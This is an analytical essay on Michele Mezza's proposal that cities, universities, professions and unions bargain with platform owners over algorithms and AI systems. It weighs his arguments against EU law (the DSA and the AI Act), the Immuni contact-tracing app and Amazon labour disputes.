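# Michele Mezza on negotiating the algorithm: how citizens, workers and journalists could control AI systems

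## Who Michele Mezza is and why he treats algorithms as a form of power

Michele Mezza is an Italian journalist and essayist. Since 2018 he has argued that algorithms, and now AI systems, are a form of power, and that the people subject to it should bargain with the companies that hold it. In this bargaining, which he calls negotiating the algorithm, owners and users would agree on what a system is for, which data it uses, which rules it follows and how its owner may use it.

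Mezza came to the subject from broadcasting. According to the jacket of his *Algoritmi di libertà* ("Algorithms of freedom", 2018), he reported from the Soviet Union and China for the radio news of Rai, Italy's public broadcaster, worked in 1993 on the plan to unify its radio news services, and in 1998 drew up the project for the all-news channel RaiNews24. He teaches at the University of Naples Federico II. Before 2018 his books dealt mostly with journalism, though one already had a subtitle about not being "subjects of Google or Facebook", according to La Voce di New York's *Giornalismi nella rete* (2015).

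The bargaining idea appears in *Algoritmi*, a short note from about 2016 that Mezza wrote with the public relations expert Toni Muzi Falconi. They asked who negotiates the algorithm, with whom, and with what values and interests. They gave one example of a possible deal, in which a company may use a person's data for free if that person may use the company's computing power for free. For Mezza, computing power includes both hardware and the capacity to shape what people do by processing data.

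### Calculators and calculated

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that turns an input into an output. Long division is one, and so is the program that orders the posts in a news feed. The feed is a good example of what worries Mezza.

Suppose a social network has a thousand posts it could show a user. For each post, a program estimates how likely the user is to click on it, comment on it or linger over it. It multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company's staff have chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. If the staff raise the weight on comments, posts that start quarrels may rank higher. The user sees the order but not the weights, and the program uses every reaction as data for later estimates.

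Mezza calls the few people who set the weights and direct computing systems the calculators (*calcolanti*). Users are among the calculated (*calcolati*), the many whose behaviour those systems measure and steer. In a 2018 debate at the Fondazione Bassetti, a Milan foundation concerned with responsibility in innovation, he described this division as a battle "between many men and few men, and not between men and machines".

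The estimates depend on profiling, which means building a description of a person from data to predict or influence what that person does. Mezza described the process in an interview with Santaniello (2022), *Live Chat con Michele Mezza su Net-war Ucraina*. A company collects the traces that someone leaves, combines them with other data, infers a psychological portrait and then addresses that person alone. He objects most to combining the data, because in his view no consent form that people sign covers it. He also thinks that profiling reverses the older logic of advertising, which pushed individuals into a mass because masses are predictable. Profilers instead separate each individual from the group and work on them one at a time.

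His main example is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used personal data to aim political messages at individual voters. Mezza says that it bombarded a few hundred thousand people in contestable districts until they moved in the desired direction. He describes the targeting well enough but doesn't show how many votes changed. He also says that Spotify predicts the music people will like in five years and, because it is also a producer, can make them like what it has decided to produce. But predicting a taste is different from creating one, and he gives no evidence that Spotify can create tastes.

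### The argument of 2018

*Algoritmi di libertà* builds the case for negotiation from this picture, starting with the claim that algorithms are not neutral because they carry the aims of whoever commissioned them. Mezza told Santaniello that behind an automatic system "there is always an owner", who paid for it to obtain a result and a power. He and Muzi Falconi had illustrated the point with a letter from Facebook to the US Senate's commerce committee. Facebook answered accusations that it manipulated the sorting of information by pointing to possible but isolated actions of individual technicians. Mezza and Muzi Falconi doubted that anyone could call such sorting objective while its categories and selection rules stayed unknown and users had no alternative to them.

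The next step in the argument is that the people subject to the system can see its inputs and outputs but not its workings, so for them it is a black box. In the passage quoted on the book's jacket, Mezza asks whether a power like profiling can remain available only to whoever pays most, unknown even to the people being profiled.

Mezza writes that "every law is always the consequence of a conflict of interests", of a confrontation of powers and of a social negotiation. No such negotiation exists over algorithms, an absence he calls the black hole in front of us, so somebody has to start one. In the publisher's text, the bargaining parties are communities of users, including cities, universities and professions.

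At the Bassetti debate, Mezza argued that owners should have to bargain over their algorithms because an algorithm is a public space. He said it can unbalance a society as much as health care, schooling or the news can, so neither the algorithm nor its underlying database can be left to the owner's discretion alone. He later added a legal argument, that nobody can patent an algorithm because it always belongs to a collective work. This argument is weak, because European patent law excludes mathematical methods for being abstract, whoever contributed to them, and companies protect their ranking systems by keeping them secret. The argument from public effects is better and doesn't need the patent point.

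The claim about law is the most important one, and it is hard to test. If lobbying over a draft counts as conflict, every law grows out of conflict and the claim excludes nothing. If conflict requires organised groups on both sides, there are exceptions, since legislators sometimes act before the people they want to protect have organised. The claim that no bargaining existed holds up better for 2018. That year, VareseNews' *Gli algoritmi governano la nostra vita* (2018) noted that Susanna Camusso, then leader of Italy's largest union confederation, was putting bargaining over algorithms at the centre of union action. Unions had not yet put that programme into practice. Mezza told Di Corinto (2025), in *Sovranità digitale e guerra algoritmica*, that there was still little room for social negotiation over AI.

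Mezza doesn't show that bargaining works better than other ways of restraining a powerful company, such as regulation, competition or independent audits. Several speakers pressed him on this in 2018.

### From algorithms to AI systems

After a book on the pandemic, *Il contagio dell'algoritmo* (2020), Mezza turned to war. *Net-war* (2022) covers Ukraine, and *Connessi a morte* (2024) covers exploding pagers and election chatbots. *Guerre in codice* ("Wars in code", 2025) combines these themes. He uses "war" to mean a permanent condition that extends well beyond armies, into finance, news and elections.

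The book makes a stronger claim about technology than the 2018 one. Giovannelli (2026), in *La guerra che non vediamo*, quotes Mezza as writing that AI systems are more than consumer goods or efficient tools because they carry "a vision of the world" and an ontology, a set of categories for sorting reality, that steers political, military and economic decisions. A news feed's weights reflect its owner's aim. That aim is built more deeply into a chatbot, because the developer chooses the training text and rewards some kinds of answer over others before anyone uses it. According to VareseNews' *Dati, algoritmi e sovranità* (2026), Mezza described this as a matter of language at a talk in February 2026, saying that "if you speak the way Silicon Valley thinks", the match is not even played.

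Manuela Pizzagalli, a biomedical engineer who had served on Italy's national task force on AI, took the opposite view in a 2020 debate on Mezza's pandemic book. According to Pellizzone's summary, she said that technology is neutral in itself and stops being neutral when someone applies it. That seems right for a database or a sensor, but it is harder to defend for a language model, because no version of the model predates its developers' choices.

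Mezza told Di Corinto that a state has digital sovereignty when its citizens can select and personalise their digital tools themselves, depending on the owners only for the initial set-up. But if a model reflects a view of the world, much of that view enters during the set-up. Citizens who personalise the model afterwards would be adjusting a system whose basic categories the owner had already fixed. To be consistent, Mezza would have to include training in the bargaining as well.

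Mezza also uses harsher language about profiling in the new book. He used to describe it as a commercial impertinence, but now calls it "an act of programmed violence", and in the February talk "a form of preventive violence", because it builds an identity for someone, attaches labels to it and anticipates what the person will do. He uses the word for a purpose, since people will put up with a nuisance, or accept a discount for it, but not violence. But the word is too broad. Mezza treats alike the software that picks a military target and the software that picks a persuadable voter, though the harm they do is different even if their logic may be similar.

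Third, he thinks sovereignty is moving from states to computing centres. In 2020 he was already calling these centres "hyperstates", because they could forecast the spread of the virus place by place and influence people's behaviour, using data that governments lacked. He found a more concrete case in Ukraine. He told Santaniello that when Elon Musk made the Starlink satellite network available to the Ukrainian resistance, a private magnate had entered geopolitics with his own technology and money, and had in effect privatised the war. By 2026 he was describing platforms that influence security, information and even health care through the data they manage.

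Federica Lucivero, a researcher in ethics and data at Oxford, had a good reply to the 2020 version. She agreed that the state had played a secondary part in handling pandemic data, but said it had chosen that part. Governments could have made contact-tracing apps compulsory and kept the data on public servers. Instead, they left the matter to individual citizens, and so avoided hard questions about data governance and social justice. If she is right, governments chose to give up some of the sovereignty that Mezza sees them losing, and could take it back.

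In 2018 Mezza described a few calculators and many calculated, but in *Guerre in codice* we are all both, hunters and prey at once. This fits a world in which anyone can use a chatbot, but it makes it harder to tell who should negotiate with whom. A shopkeeper who uses AI to profile customers, while a platform profiles the shopkeeper, belongs on both sides of the negotiation.

### Why he is no opponent of technology

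Mezza still does not want less technology. In the same February 2026 talk, he said we are living through "the ten happiest years of humanity" because billions of people can enter the public sphere for the first time and inform others from below. He praised patients who consult online communities before they see a doctor. At the Bassetti debate, he quoted Adriano Olivetti, the industrialist whose company built early Italian computers, on electronics leading people towards a new condition of freedom.

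His optimism rests on a belief that computing tends to spread outwards. *Guerre in codice*, as quoted by Giovannelli, contrasts the centralisation of military strategy with an "irrepressible tendency" to decentralise, which AI inherits from computing. He therefore doesn't want a European Silicon Valley, a race he considers lost, and prefers a more distributed model. But a billion people may use a system whose aims a few hundred employees set. Mezza recognises this, and has described AI as something that reaches every individual while only its owners manage it. Decentralised use gives people a reason to bargain, and perhaps some means, but it doesn't give them control of the model's weights.

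### If calculation is authoritarian, what is there to bargain over?

In his April 2023 essay *La potenza di calcolo come scontro fra calcolanti e calcolati*, Mezza writes that calculation has an authoritarian nature whoever owns it, which seems to undercut his whole proposal. He quotes the media theorist Alexander Galloway as saying that the algorithm is the only human expression that converts meaning into behaviour and is thereby "unknowingly executable", meaning that people carry it out without being aware of it. He takes from the mathematician Paolo Zellini the idea that the "virtually despotic character" of algorithms lies in their prescriptive structure, since they consist of commands.

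A few months earlier, Mezza had blamed the owners. If the problem is the form of calculation itself, changing the owner won't fix it, and a contract with the current owner may not either.

The essay is easier to defend if "whoever owns it" is read as a fair point against nationalisation. Mezza is responding there to people on the left who want public ownership of digital infrastructure. He argues that even a democratic state would have an unequal relationship with the people whose data it processed. In his view, Italy needs something like its cooperative movement more than it needs a state holding company for algorithms. Such a movement could reprogram what the market supplies by changing the rules and purposes of systems that others have built.

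"Authoritarian" is still a stronger word than Zellini's argument supports. A recipe is prescriptive too, but the cook can read it, skip a step or use another book. The feed differs because its instructions are hidden and its users have no comparable alternative. People can bargain over both conditions. Mezza came close to making this point in 2018, when he said that civilisation begins once "unknowingly" becomes "knowingly".

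Giulio Giorello, the philosopher of science who wrote the preface to *Algoritmi di libertà*, answered more directly in the passage that VareseNews printed: algorithms are everywhere, but they "are not omnipotent". People learned this through mathematical thinking, which can examine its own limits, and he thought that algorithms could become allies of emancipation. At the Bassetti debate he explained that some things are not computable even in principle. The best-known example is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

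This is beyond dispute as mathematics, but it is only an analogy when applied to politics. A company that steers readers doesn't need to compute the uncomputable; it only needs to guess right somewhat more often than chance. Giorello's other remark in the debate is more useful. He said that the danger lies in how people use and manage algorithms and in the lack of transparency, and that the defence is critical sense. People can change those things. His remark also means that Giorello, who introduced Mezza's book, would have had to reject the sentence Mezza wrote five years later, at least if he took it literally.

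### Objections at the Bassetti debate

The Fondazione Bassetti's summary of the debate, held on 24 April 2018, records some resistance to the book's diagnosis. Marco Vitale agreed that people had reason to fear the concentration of economic and financial power, but denied that algorithms were the cause. He said democracy was melting away for lack of thought and of political and social vision. Mezza can accept much of this, since he too blames owners and a silent political class. But if Vitale is right, a society could get every ranking formula fully disclosed and still be governed as badly as before.

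Piero Bassetti, the foundation's president, saw algorithms as a possible restraint on power, because a ruler who must apply a formula that others can know has less room to act on whim. Two examples from the same evening support him. Giampaolo Azzoni mentioned cricket, where a formula settles matches cut short by rain and both teams know in advance that it will apply. Alfonso Scarano, a financial analyst, described harm that comes from human judgement within a calculation. He complained that a credit rating might rest on five parameters, but the agency had so much discretion over them that small adjustments could shift wealth.

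Silvia Figini, a statistician at the University of Pavia, offered a different remedy. She said an algorithm has no intelligence by itself, so an expert in the field must instruct it and interpret its results. It should also meet set requirements and not be a black box, and she added that financial risk rules already forbade some methods, including neural networks. This alternative was missing from the 2018 argument. Experts and regulators can check whether a credit model is accurate, but Mezza has the better case for asking the people who get scored whether a bank should score them on their shopping habits.

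The objection that holds up best today came from Muzi Falconi, Mezza's co-author on the early note, who asked what would happen if algorithms began to program themselves. If they already did, he said, it would no longer make sense to talk about democracy or relations inside companies. Mezza's later point that every system has an owner behind it partly answers this by identifying whom to bargain with, but it leaves open whether the owner can keep the bargain. A company that can't predict what its system will do can still promise tests, records and a way to switch it off, but it can't honestly promise results.

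Mezza himself replied that evening that state rules would not civilise the algorithm. He said that would take a "permanent social process" of continuous negotiation, including conflict, as when industry introduced the assembly line. He has kept the comparison ever since, though a single user who closes an app costs its owner almost nothing, whereas assembly-line workers could stop the line and cost the owner money for every hour it stood still.

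## Which parties should negotiate, and what law and the state can do

A single user can't do a platform much harm, so Mezza's proposal depends on finding organised groups that can. His one test for a negotiating party, set out in an April 2023 essay on computing power for the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, a left-wing research centre in Rome, is that it must be able to hurt its adversary. He rules out workers, consumers and users as "ineffective categories" and proposes cities, universities and professions.

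The test describes fairly well how bargaining works, since a company gives something up when refusing would do it more harm. But it doesn't identify who deserves a say. A patient whose hospital uses a triage program has a great deal at stake but can do the supplier almost no harm. Somebody stronger would have to bargain for the patient, so Mezza's candidates need both leverage over the owner and a claim to speak for the calculated.

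Mezza also argues that groups should bargain early, because once an app is finished it is too late. He quotes a proverb about hunters, who should wait at the ponds where jaguars drink instead of chasing them across the savanna. He identifies two such places for bargaining. One is research, at the point where basic science turns into products and companies decide what it will be used for. The other is language, through which he thinks digital systems influence people's minds.

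### Cities

When cities buy "smart city" services, such as traffic control and software for running public offices, they hand over functions that used to be public. Mezza says that much of the big technology companies' revenue comes from this business. He gives no figure, and it isn't true of Google or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. A city can still matter a lot to a supplier that wants its contract.

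Mezza wants a "regulatory plan" for intelligence and memory, modelled on the town plan. He recalls that in the 1960s Italian cities fought property speculators by planning land use, and that in the process political parties acquired expertise and architects became political leaders. He doesn't say what the new plan would contain, but it might specify which data a service may collect in the city, who keeps them and what others may do with them.

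The comparison leaves out that town plans work because a landowner can't move the land and can't legally build on it without a permit. No Italian mayor has such power over a model that a company trains in California. Cities do have power over their own contracts, and sometimes over licences for taxis or holiday lets.

In the 2020 debate that Pellizzone summarised, Mezza claimed two victories of this kind. He said that London's mayor had demanded Uber's data that February because it amounted to the city's real town plan, that Copenhagen had done the same with Airbnb, and that both cities had won. Both examples are weaker than he suggests. London's main dispute with Uber in that period was about its licence, which the transport authority had refused to renew in November 2019 over passenger safety. A court granted the company a new one in September 2020, a month before Mezza spoke. Denmark's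 best-known deal with Airbnb, from 2018, was made by the national tax authorities, not Copenhagen, and concerned the reporting of hosts' income.

Barcelona is closer to what he wants. In the late 2010s the city began writing data clauses into its contracts, and Francesca Bria, then its technology chief, said the clauses required Vodafone to give city hall machine-readable data every month. Barcelona could ask for this because Vodafone wanted the contract. Once a city has signed and moved its services onto a supplier's system, leaving becomes expensive and the supplier gains leverage. Smaller cities would probably have to buy together to get similar terms.

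### Universities

Mezza likes universities because they contain both users of digital systems and people who can check those systems. He wants them to verify research and help reprogram algorithms. Their main weakness, he complains, is that Italy's leading universities take funding and sponsorship from the brands they ought to be checking. American universities do better in his account, because they backed ethics staff whom Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook had dismissed for their criticism.

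European law now offers a way to test whether universities can act as checkers. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets researchers request data that the largest platforms don't publish. Previously, such access depended on what the companies volunteered, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator that handles most of these requests. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or children, and publish their results free of charge.

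So far researchers have gained very little from it. The European Commission (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026. According to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg in September that regulators had not yet approved any.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) recounts a team's own application for TikTok data, submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of the team's members had already taken part in a pilot on access procedures. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator told the team it had failed five of seven criteria, partly because it had not said enough about its independence from commercial interests. The law therefore requires the independence that Mezza finds missing in Italy, and a university whose laboratory carries a platform's name may struggle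 to prove it.

Researchers apply to the platforms for data that are already public, and whether they get it depends a lot on the owner's attitude. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

Even with the data, a university has no service it can withdraw to put pressure on a company. It can embarrass the company or give a regulator the evidence for a fine, which is useful, but its leverage then depends on somebody else. Researchers have asked for the results of the tests in which platforms try different versions of a feature on different users. These would help Mezza's cause directly, because they would show what the staff knew about a change before making it.

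### Professions

The professions on Mezza's list are journalists, doctors, lawyers, engineers and public officials, organised at national and European level. Software is taking over decisions in their fields that used to require judgement, and he thinks health care is the most important case.

Mezza doesn't explain how they would hurt a supplier. Presumably professionals would refuse to use its system. A hospital has little use for a diagnostic program that its doctors won't rely on, and the law often requires a qualified person to take responsibility for the result. But a refusal hurts the hospital and perhaps its patients first, and hurts the supplier only if enough hospitals cancel. Professional bodies also exist partly to protect their members, so doctors bargaining over a diagnostic system might get shorter hours or protection from lawsuits without changing who holds the patients' data.

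In 2023 Mezza complained that the journalists' congress had ignored AI completely. VareseNews' *I dati e le nuove gerarchie di poteri. Cosa può fare l'informazione?* (2020) reports, however, that the national order of journalists was already beginning to train its members to work with data. Such training helps journalists understand a supplier's contract, but it doesn't give the supplier a reason to change the terms.

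### Law without a union

Mezza writes that law is a precondition but does not solve the problem. In law's favour, he quotes the nineteenth-century preacher Lacordaire, for whom freedom oppresses and law liberates when one side is strong and the other weak. He also credits EU rules and the Italian privacy authority's "slender" intervention with hindering the platforms.

The Forum Disuguaglianze e Diversità, a network that campaigns against inequality, published a manifesto on freeing knowledge from monopoly. Mezza likened its demands to the Workers' Statute of 1970, the Italian law that guaranteed rights inside the workplace, and asked who would now play the part of the FLM, the joint federation of metalworkers' unions. In his account, the rights in the statute took effect only because factory councils and area councils enforced them.

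Mezza is right that the statute needed people to use it, and the timing supports him, since the mass strikes of the "hot autumn" came in 1969, a year before the law. But the statute also strengthened the unions by letting workers hold meetings during working hours and letting unions take employers to court for anti-union conduct. A law on algorithms could similarly strengthen organised users by giving them a right to information, a right to sue or a right to make the owner bargain. Mezza treats law mainly as something that a social movement later makes effective, so he gives too little attention to laws that would help a movement form.

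### A Legacoop of the algorithm

The same suspicion of the state explains Mezza's remark that what Italy lacks is a Legacoop of the algorithm, not an IRI. IRI was the holding company through which the Italian state owned much of the country's steel, shipping, motorways and broadcasting. Legacoop is a league of cooperatives, which are member-owned businesses. An IRI of the algorithm would build a national champion to compete with Google, whereas a Legacoop would adapt existing products, including their ethical and linguistic assumptions.

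In the same essay he says the state should be an impresario of digital innovation, not an entrepreneur. That seems sensible for a country that can't match American spending on computing. A cooperative of clinics or small newspapers could hire engineers that no single member could afford, and buy as one customer. But it would still depend on suppliers for the underlying systems, who could raise prices or withdraw a product.

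Mezza also wants to treat data as a commons, which nobody may own privately. He thinks the left lost this fight in the mid-1970s, when companies turned software into private property while people marched for the "centrality" of the working class. He still held this view in February 2026, when, according to VareseNews, he said that nobody has the right to privatise data and that cities and local areas should negotiate alongside states, starting with transparent data management and a duty to make data traceable.

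A working commons has rules, such as how many animals each villager may graze on a shared pasture and what happens to anyone who cheats. Mezza hasn't proposed such rules for data, and they are harder to write, because barring a hospital from selling a patient's record doesn't mean everyone should have access to it. He objects strongly to companies combining data from different sources, but a common pool would make that easier. The 2020 debate on data and journalism, whose speakers included Antonello Soro, a former head of Italy's privacy authority, focused on this conflict between personal freedom and the sharing that prevention requires.

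### The contact-tracing app

Three years before the essay, Mezza gave the state a larger role. According to Pellizzone's summary, *Il contagio dell'algoritmo* calls for returning power to the public, entrusting institutions with managing people's data, and improving digital skills. The argument came from the epidemic, when, according to a chapter by the virologist Andrea Crisanti, only the technology platforms had the data needed to predict the spread of the virus.

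A public body could hold data on behalf of a commons, which would reconcile the book with the essay, but Mezza doesn't work this out. In the 2020 debate, he said that regulating computing power was one possible response, and cited the Italian competition authority's investigation of Google. But he thought it more effective for communities to organise and bargain.

Italy's contact-tracing app, Immuni, shows how weak a state's position can be. Such apps make phones exchange random codes over Bluetooth when they are close together. In a centralised design, the phones send their contact data to a public server, and a health authority works out whom to warn. In a decentralised design, the data stay on the phones, and each phone checks whether it has been near an infected person's phone.

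Italy began with the centralised design. According to Trucco's legal study *App Immuni* (2020), the government chose Bending Spoons as its developer partly because the company's product suited a European project of that type. But Apple and Google control the software on nearly all smartphones, and in April 2020 they announced a shared interface for contact tracing. The interface made Bluetooth work better and saved battery life, but only official health apps that had a decentralised design and collected no location data could use it, according to *COVID-19 and Digital Contact Tracing*. *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps* points out that the companies also decided which apps could use the interface and for how long.

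Italy changed its design, but a government decree of 30 April still called for a single national platform that used only infrastructure on Italian territory. Trucco argues that this wording presupposed the centralised system. The privacy authority accepted that the country could not have built anything as reliable in the time available, but it wanted Apple and Google to explain how they calculated the risk of exposure and how often the system produced false alarms. The request was reasonable, but Italy made it after committing to the interface.

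Other governments didn't do much better. According to *Blind-sided by privacy* (Sharon, 2020), French officials asked for a way around the restrictions and were told that the companies would support only decentralised apps. A Latvian representative described running into a "Silicon Valley-built brick wall". By Mezza's test, these states had no seat at the negotiating table, because they needed the interface quickly and could withhold nothing that Apple or Google needed.

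Google (2020), however, replied in a letter to American state attorneys general that the terms reflected extensive feedback from public health experts and that some governments had chosen not to use the interface. Sharon also notes that European academics had designed and campaigned for a decentralised system, and that the European Parliament wanted one too. The companies adopted most of what the academics had proposed. University researchers therefore shaped a technology that hundreds of millions of people carried, although they had no means of putting pressure on anyone. Their proposal suited the owners. Relying on that is less dependable than bargaining, but in this case it was quicker.

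The terms don't explain why Immuni failed, either. The British app eventually used the same Apple and Google interface, and it prevented roughly one infection for every infected user who agreed to alert their contacts. *"Immuni" and the National Health System* (Ussai, Pistis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Immuni had been downloaded 19.2 million times by the end of 2021 but had identified only 44,880 cases, under 1% of the Italian total. Many people probably downloaded it late, to store the vaccination certificate they needed for work and travel. Local health authorities had not connected the app to their own systems, and Sardinia and Sicily had built rival apps. Even if a state had got everything it wanted from Apple, it would still have had to get its own health service to use the app.

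The 2020 discussants had focused on this domestic weakness. Federica Lucivero blamed governments for choosing a secondary role. She described a study of the English app in which some people doubted that public bodies could run it. She wanted citizens to help renegotiate the role of technology companies, more through deliberation than direct votes. Manuela Pizzagalli added that people need an education in digital citizenship before they can negotiate.

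The sociologist Aldo Bonomi read Mezza's book as a call for institutions to gain control of data. He put more weight on local communities, saying people were "tired of being counted" and wanted to count for a bit more. Piero Bassetti thought politics had to move from controlling legitimate force to controlling legitimate knowledge, because a government can't govern if it doesn't know what it needs to know. This applies to bargaining too, since Italy could hardly negotiate over a risk calculation that it had to ask Apple and Google to explain.

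### What EU law offers in late 2026

The Digital Services Act gives public authorities more power over platforms than Italy had in 2020. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. Their duties include assessing systemic risks, paying for independent audits, offering a feed that doesn't rely on profiling and explaining their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

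By Mezza's test, this makes the Commission a stronger negotiating party than any of his three candidates. It negotiates with companies under investigation, which can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes. Peers describes this as in effect a settlement. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Cities, professions and users are not parties to these talks, and the courts have not settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the act.

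Outsiders can at least read the risk assessments and audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built an AI tool to search them. Mezza warned in 2023 that without strong social initiative even well-meant rules turn into "bureaucratism", and these reports come close to that. The search tool is a small example of the outside effort he thinks such rules need.

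He also argued that technology now changes every few months, too fast for fixed rules. The Commission brought ChatGPT under the act's strictest rules only in August 2026, almost four years after its launch. It had to classify ChatGPT as a search engine because the act has no category for AI platforms.

The AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risk they pose, has moved even more slowly. It bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, so outsiders can learn something about the stage at which a model acquires its basic categories but can't bargain over it.

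Most of the act's protections for people whom AI systems assess do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as exam marking and credit scoring to December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products will follow in August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one.

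Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the EU has only postponed the problem. She objects that the act demands too much of companies, so she and Mezza would want the delay used differently. Until the end of 2027, anyone denied a loan because of an AI credit score will have to rely mainly on older data protection and consumer law.

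## Bargaining over algorithms at work

Employees are better placed than loan applicants to negotiate over an algorithm, because many of them have a union that already bargains with their employer. But in April 2021 workers at an Amazon warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, voted against unionizing. An essay that spring in Terzogiornale, an online magazine of the Italian left, treated the defeat as a lesson for unions everywhere. Mezza has written for the magazine and the essay shares much of his vocabulary, but it isn't certain that he wrote it.

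### The lesson from Alabama

Mezza describes an algorithm that intervenes between capital and labour throughout the working day in a warehouse like Amazon's. For example, software may direct a worker to the next shelf, time the trip and report long pauses to a manager. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline work. Mezza thinks it weakens the solidarity a union needs because it manages each worker separately.

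Engineers can also use the same records of how people do the job to build machines that do it instead. The writer therefore calls digital factories temporary laboratories, which collect data to abolish workers. The idea owes something to Romano Alquati, a sociologist who studied Olivetti's factories. In 1963 he wrote that cybernetics broke work into tiny individual decisions and then recombined them according to the company's plan.

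If that is right, pay and working conditions are secondary, and unions should bargain over the black box of algorithms and data that the owner uses to speed up each warehouse and plan the replacement of its staff. They should also demand a share of the gains from automation, in money and shorter hours. These are still pay and conditions, but workers would be claiming them as part of the savings from machines that their own data helped to build.

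The essay's voting figures are roughly right. Of some 5,800 eligible workers, 738 voted for the union and 1,798 against, so about 70% of those votes were against, as Bollettino ADAPT's *Protocollo Amazon, fu vera storia?* (2021) also reported. The writer infers that at least 1,500 people who had asked for a union changed their minds. This is less certain, because staff turnover at Amazon's warehouses is so high that many of them may have left before the vote. The writer also says that Amazon had doubled its minimum pay, to over $15 an hour, to keep unions out. But Amazon set that minimum across the United States in 2018, before the warehouse opened, and it was about double Alabama's legal minimum rather than double what Amazon had paid before.

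Later events fit the essay's explanation less well. The US labour board annulled the vote, largely because Amazon had arranged for a mailbox at the warehouse, which could make it look as if the company was running the election. The union narrowly lost the second vote in March 2022, by 993 to 875, with 416 disputed ballots left uncounted. In November 2024 a judge ordered a third vote. Just after the second count, Amazon workers on Staten Island in New York voted to unionise. Both campaigns had talked mostly about pay, breaks and the pace of work, so these "secondary" issues could still bring people together, and algorithmic management had not made solidarity impossible. But Amazon contested the New York result and refused to bargain.

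The essay's prediction about automation has held up better. According to an account published by Astrid, an Italian policy foundation, the New York Times saw internal documents in which Amazon planned for robots to take over much of its daily work by 2033. The plan was mainly to avoid hiring more people as sales grew. This is a problem for any union, because it can't recruit workers the company never hires.

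It might help if, as Mezza proposes, Amazon's warehouse workers organised together with employees of the companies that prepare its automation. He mentions a factory in Città di Castello, in Umbria. CMC, a company in that town, makes packing machines that Amazon uses. Its engineers know what a machine will do long before it reaches a warehouse, so they could bargain as early as Mezza recommends. But their jobs depend on selling the machine, and Mezza doesn't say how to resolve this conflict.

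### Are workers an "ineffective" category?

In a mid-2023 essay for Terzogiornale, Mezza discussed a wave of strikes by delivery riders and Amazon workers across Europe, some with reported participation of 80%. He thought there was plenty of conflict, but that the strikers asked only for somewhat better treatment and did not challenge the owner's control of the system. He contrasted them with the migrants from southern Italy who filled Milan's factories around 1960. Antonio Pizzinato, a factory worker who later led the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, had told him that these migrants demanded to bargain over how they spent their time on the assembly line.

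Mezza thinks the equivalent demand today is for data. Inspired by the Hollywood screenwriters then on strike, he proposed that platform workers and users claim full possession of their data, with screenwriters, journalists or doctors acting as their public representatives. They could then trade the data collectively.

He adds that European rules authorise this, but that overstates what the rules allow. EU data protection law lets people obtain a copy of their data and move some of it elsewhere, but it doesn't make them its owners. These rights can still help organised workers. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to tell drivers more about automated decisions that affected them. The Hollywood writers also settled for less than ownership. Under their September 2023 contract, studios can't make writers use AI and must tell them when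 material they are given was generated by AI. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts.

Only a few months earlier, Mezza had dismissed workers and users as "ineffective categories". The two positions are compatible up to a point. "Workers" is too broad a category for his test of leverage, since a studio can't replace its best screenwriters as easily as Amazon can replace a packer. In the later essay, professionals with more leverage go first and other workers join them. An early 2021 essay in Terzogiornale, also of uncertain authorship, makes a similar argument. Its writer looks to people such as Google's engineers rather than to rebuilding the old metalworkers' federation. The engineers had just formed a union and offered to use their skills to make computing power transparent.

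Still, the assembly-line workers in Mezza's favourite precedent were ordinary workers. Amazon's warehouse workers also have some power, though less than assembly-line workers had, because the company can often send orders through another warehouse, as it did during strikes in Germany. Workers across Amazon's Italian operations went on strike in March 2021, the labour minister called both sides to talks, and in September the company signed a protocol with the unions. It recognised them at national, local and company level, and allowed negotiations over shifts and workloads as well as bonuses. Software helps to set those workloads, so the protocol gives unions a way to bring the algorithm into negotiations. By Mezza's test, these workers are a negotiating party, though the protocol covers only Amazon's direct employees, and most of Amazon's drivers work for contractors.

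### What Italian unions can demand

The leader of the Italian union CGIL, Susanna Camusso, called for bargaining over algorithms before Mezza's 2018 book, though after his note with Muzi Falconi. In September 2017 she told an industry forum that "we must bargain over the algorithm too", according to VareseNews' *Camusso su Fabbrica 4.0* (2017). She argued that the company chooses an algorithm's settings, and that a union which bargains over them can influence the flow of work and people's living conditions. The CGIL in Varese held a conference on bargaining over digital innovation in October 2019 (VareseNews, 2019). After the 2021 Amazon strike, Vincenzo Vita, a left-wing politician and commentator, also called for negotiations over algorithms in an article carried by Blitz Quotidiano.

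Camusso wanted to change working conditions, a narrower aim than Mezza's, which is to change who controls computing power. A union can make progress on conditions without settling the question of control, and Italian law mostly helps with conditions.

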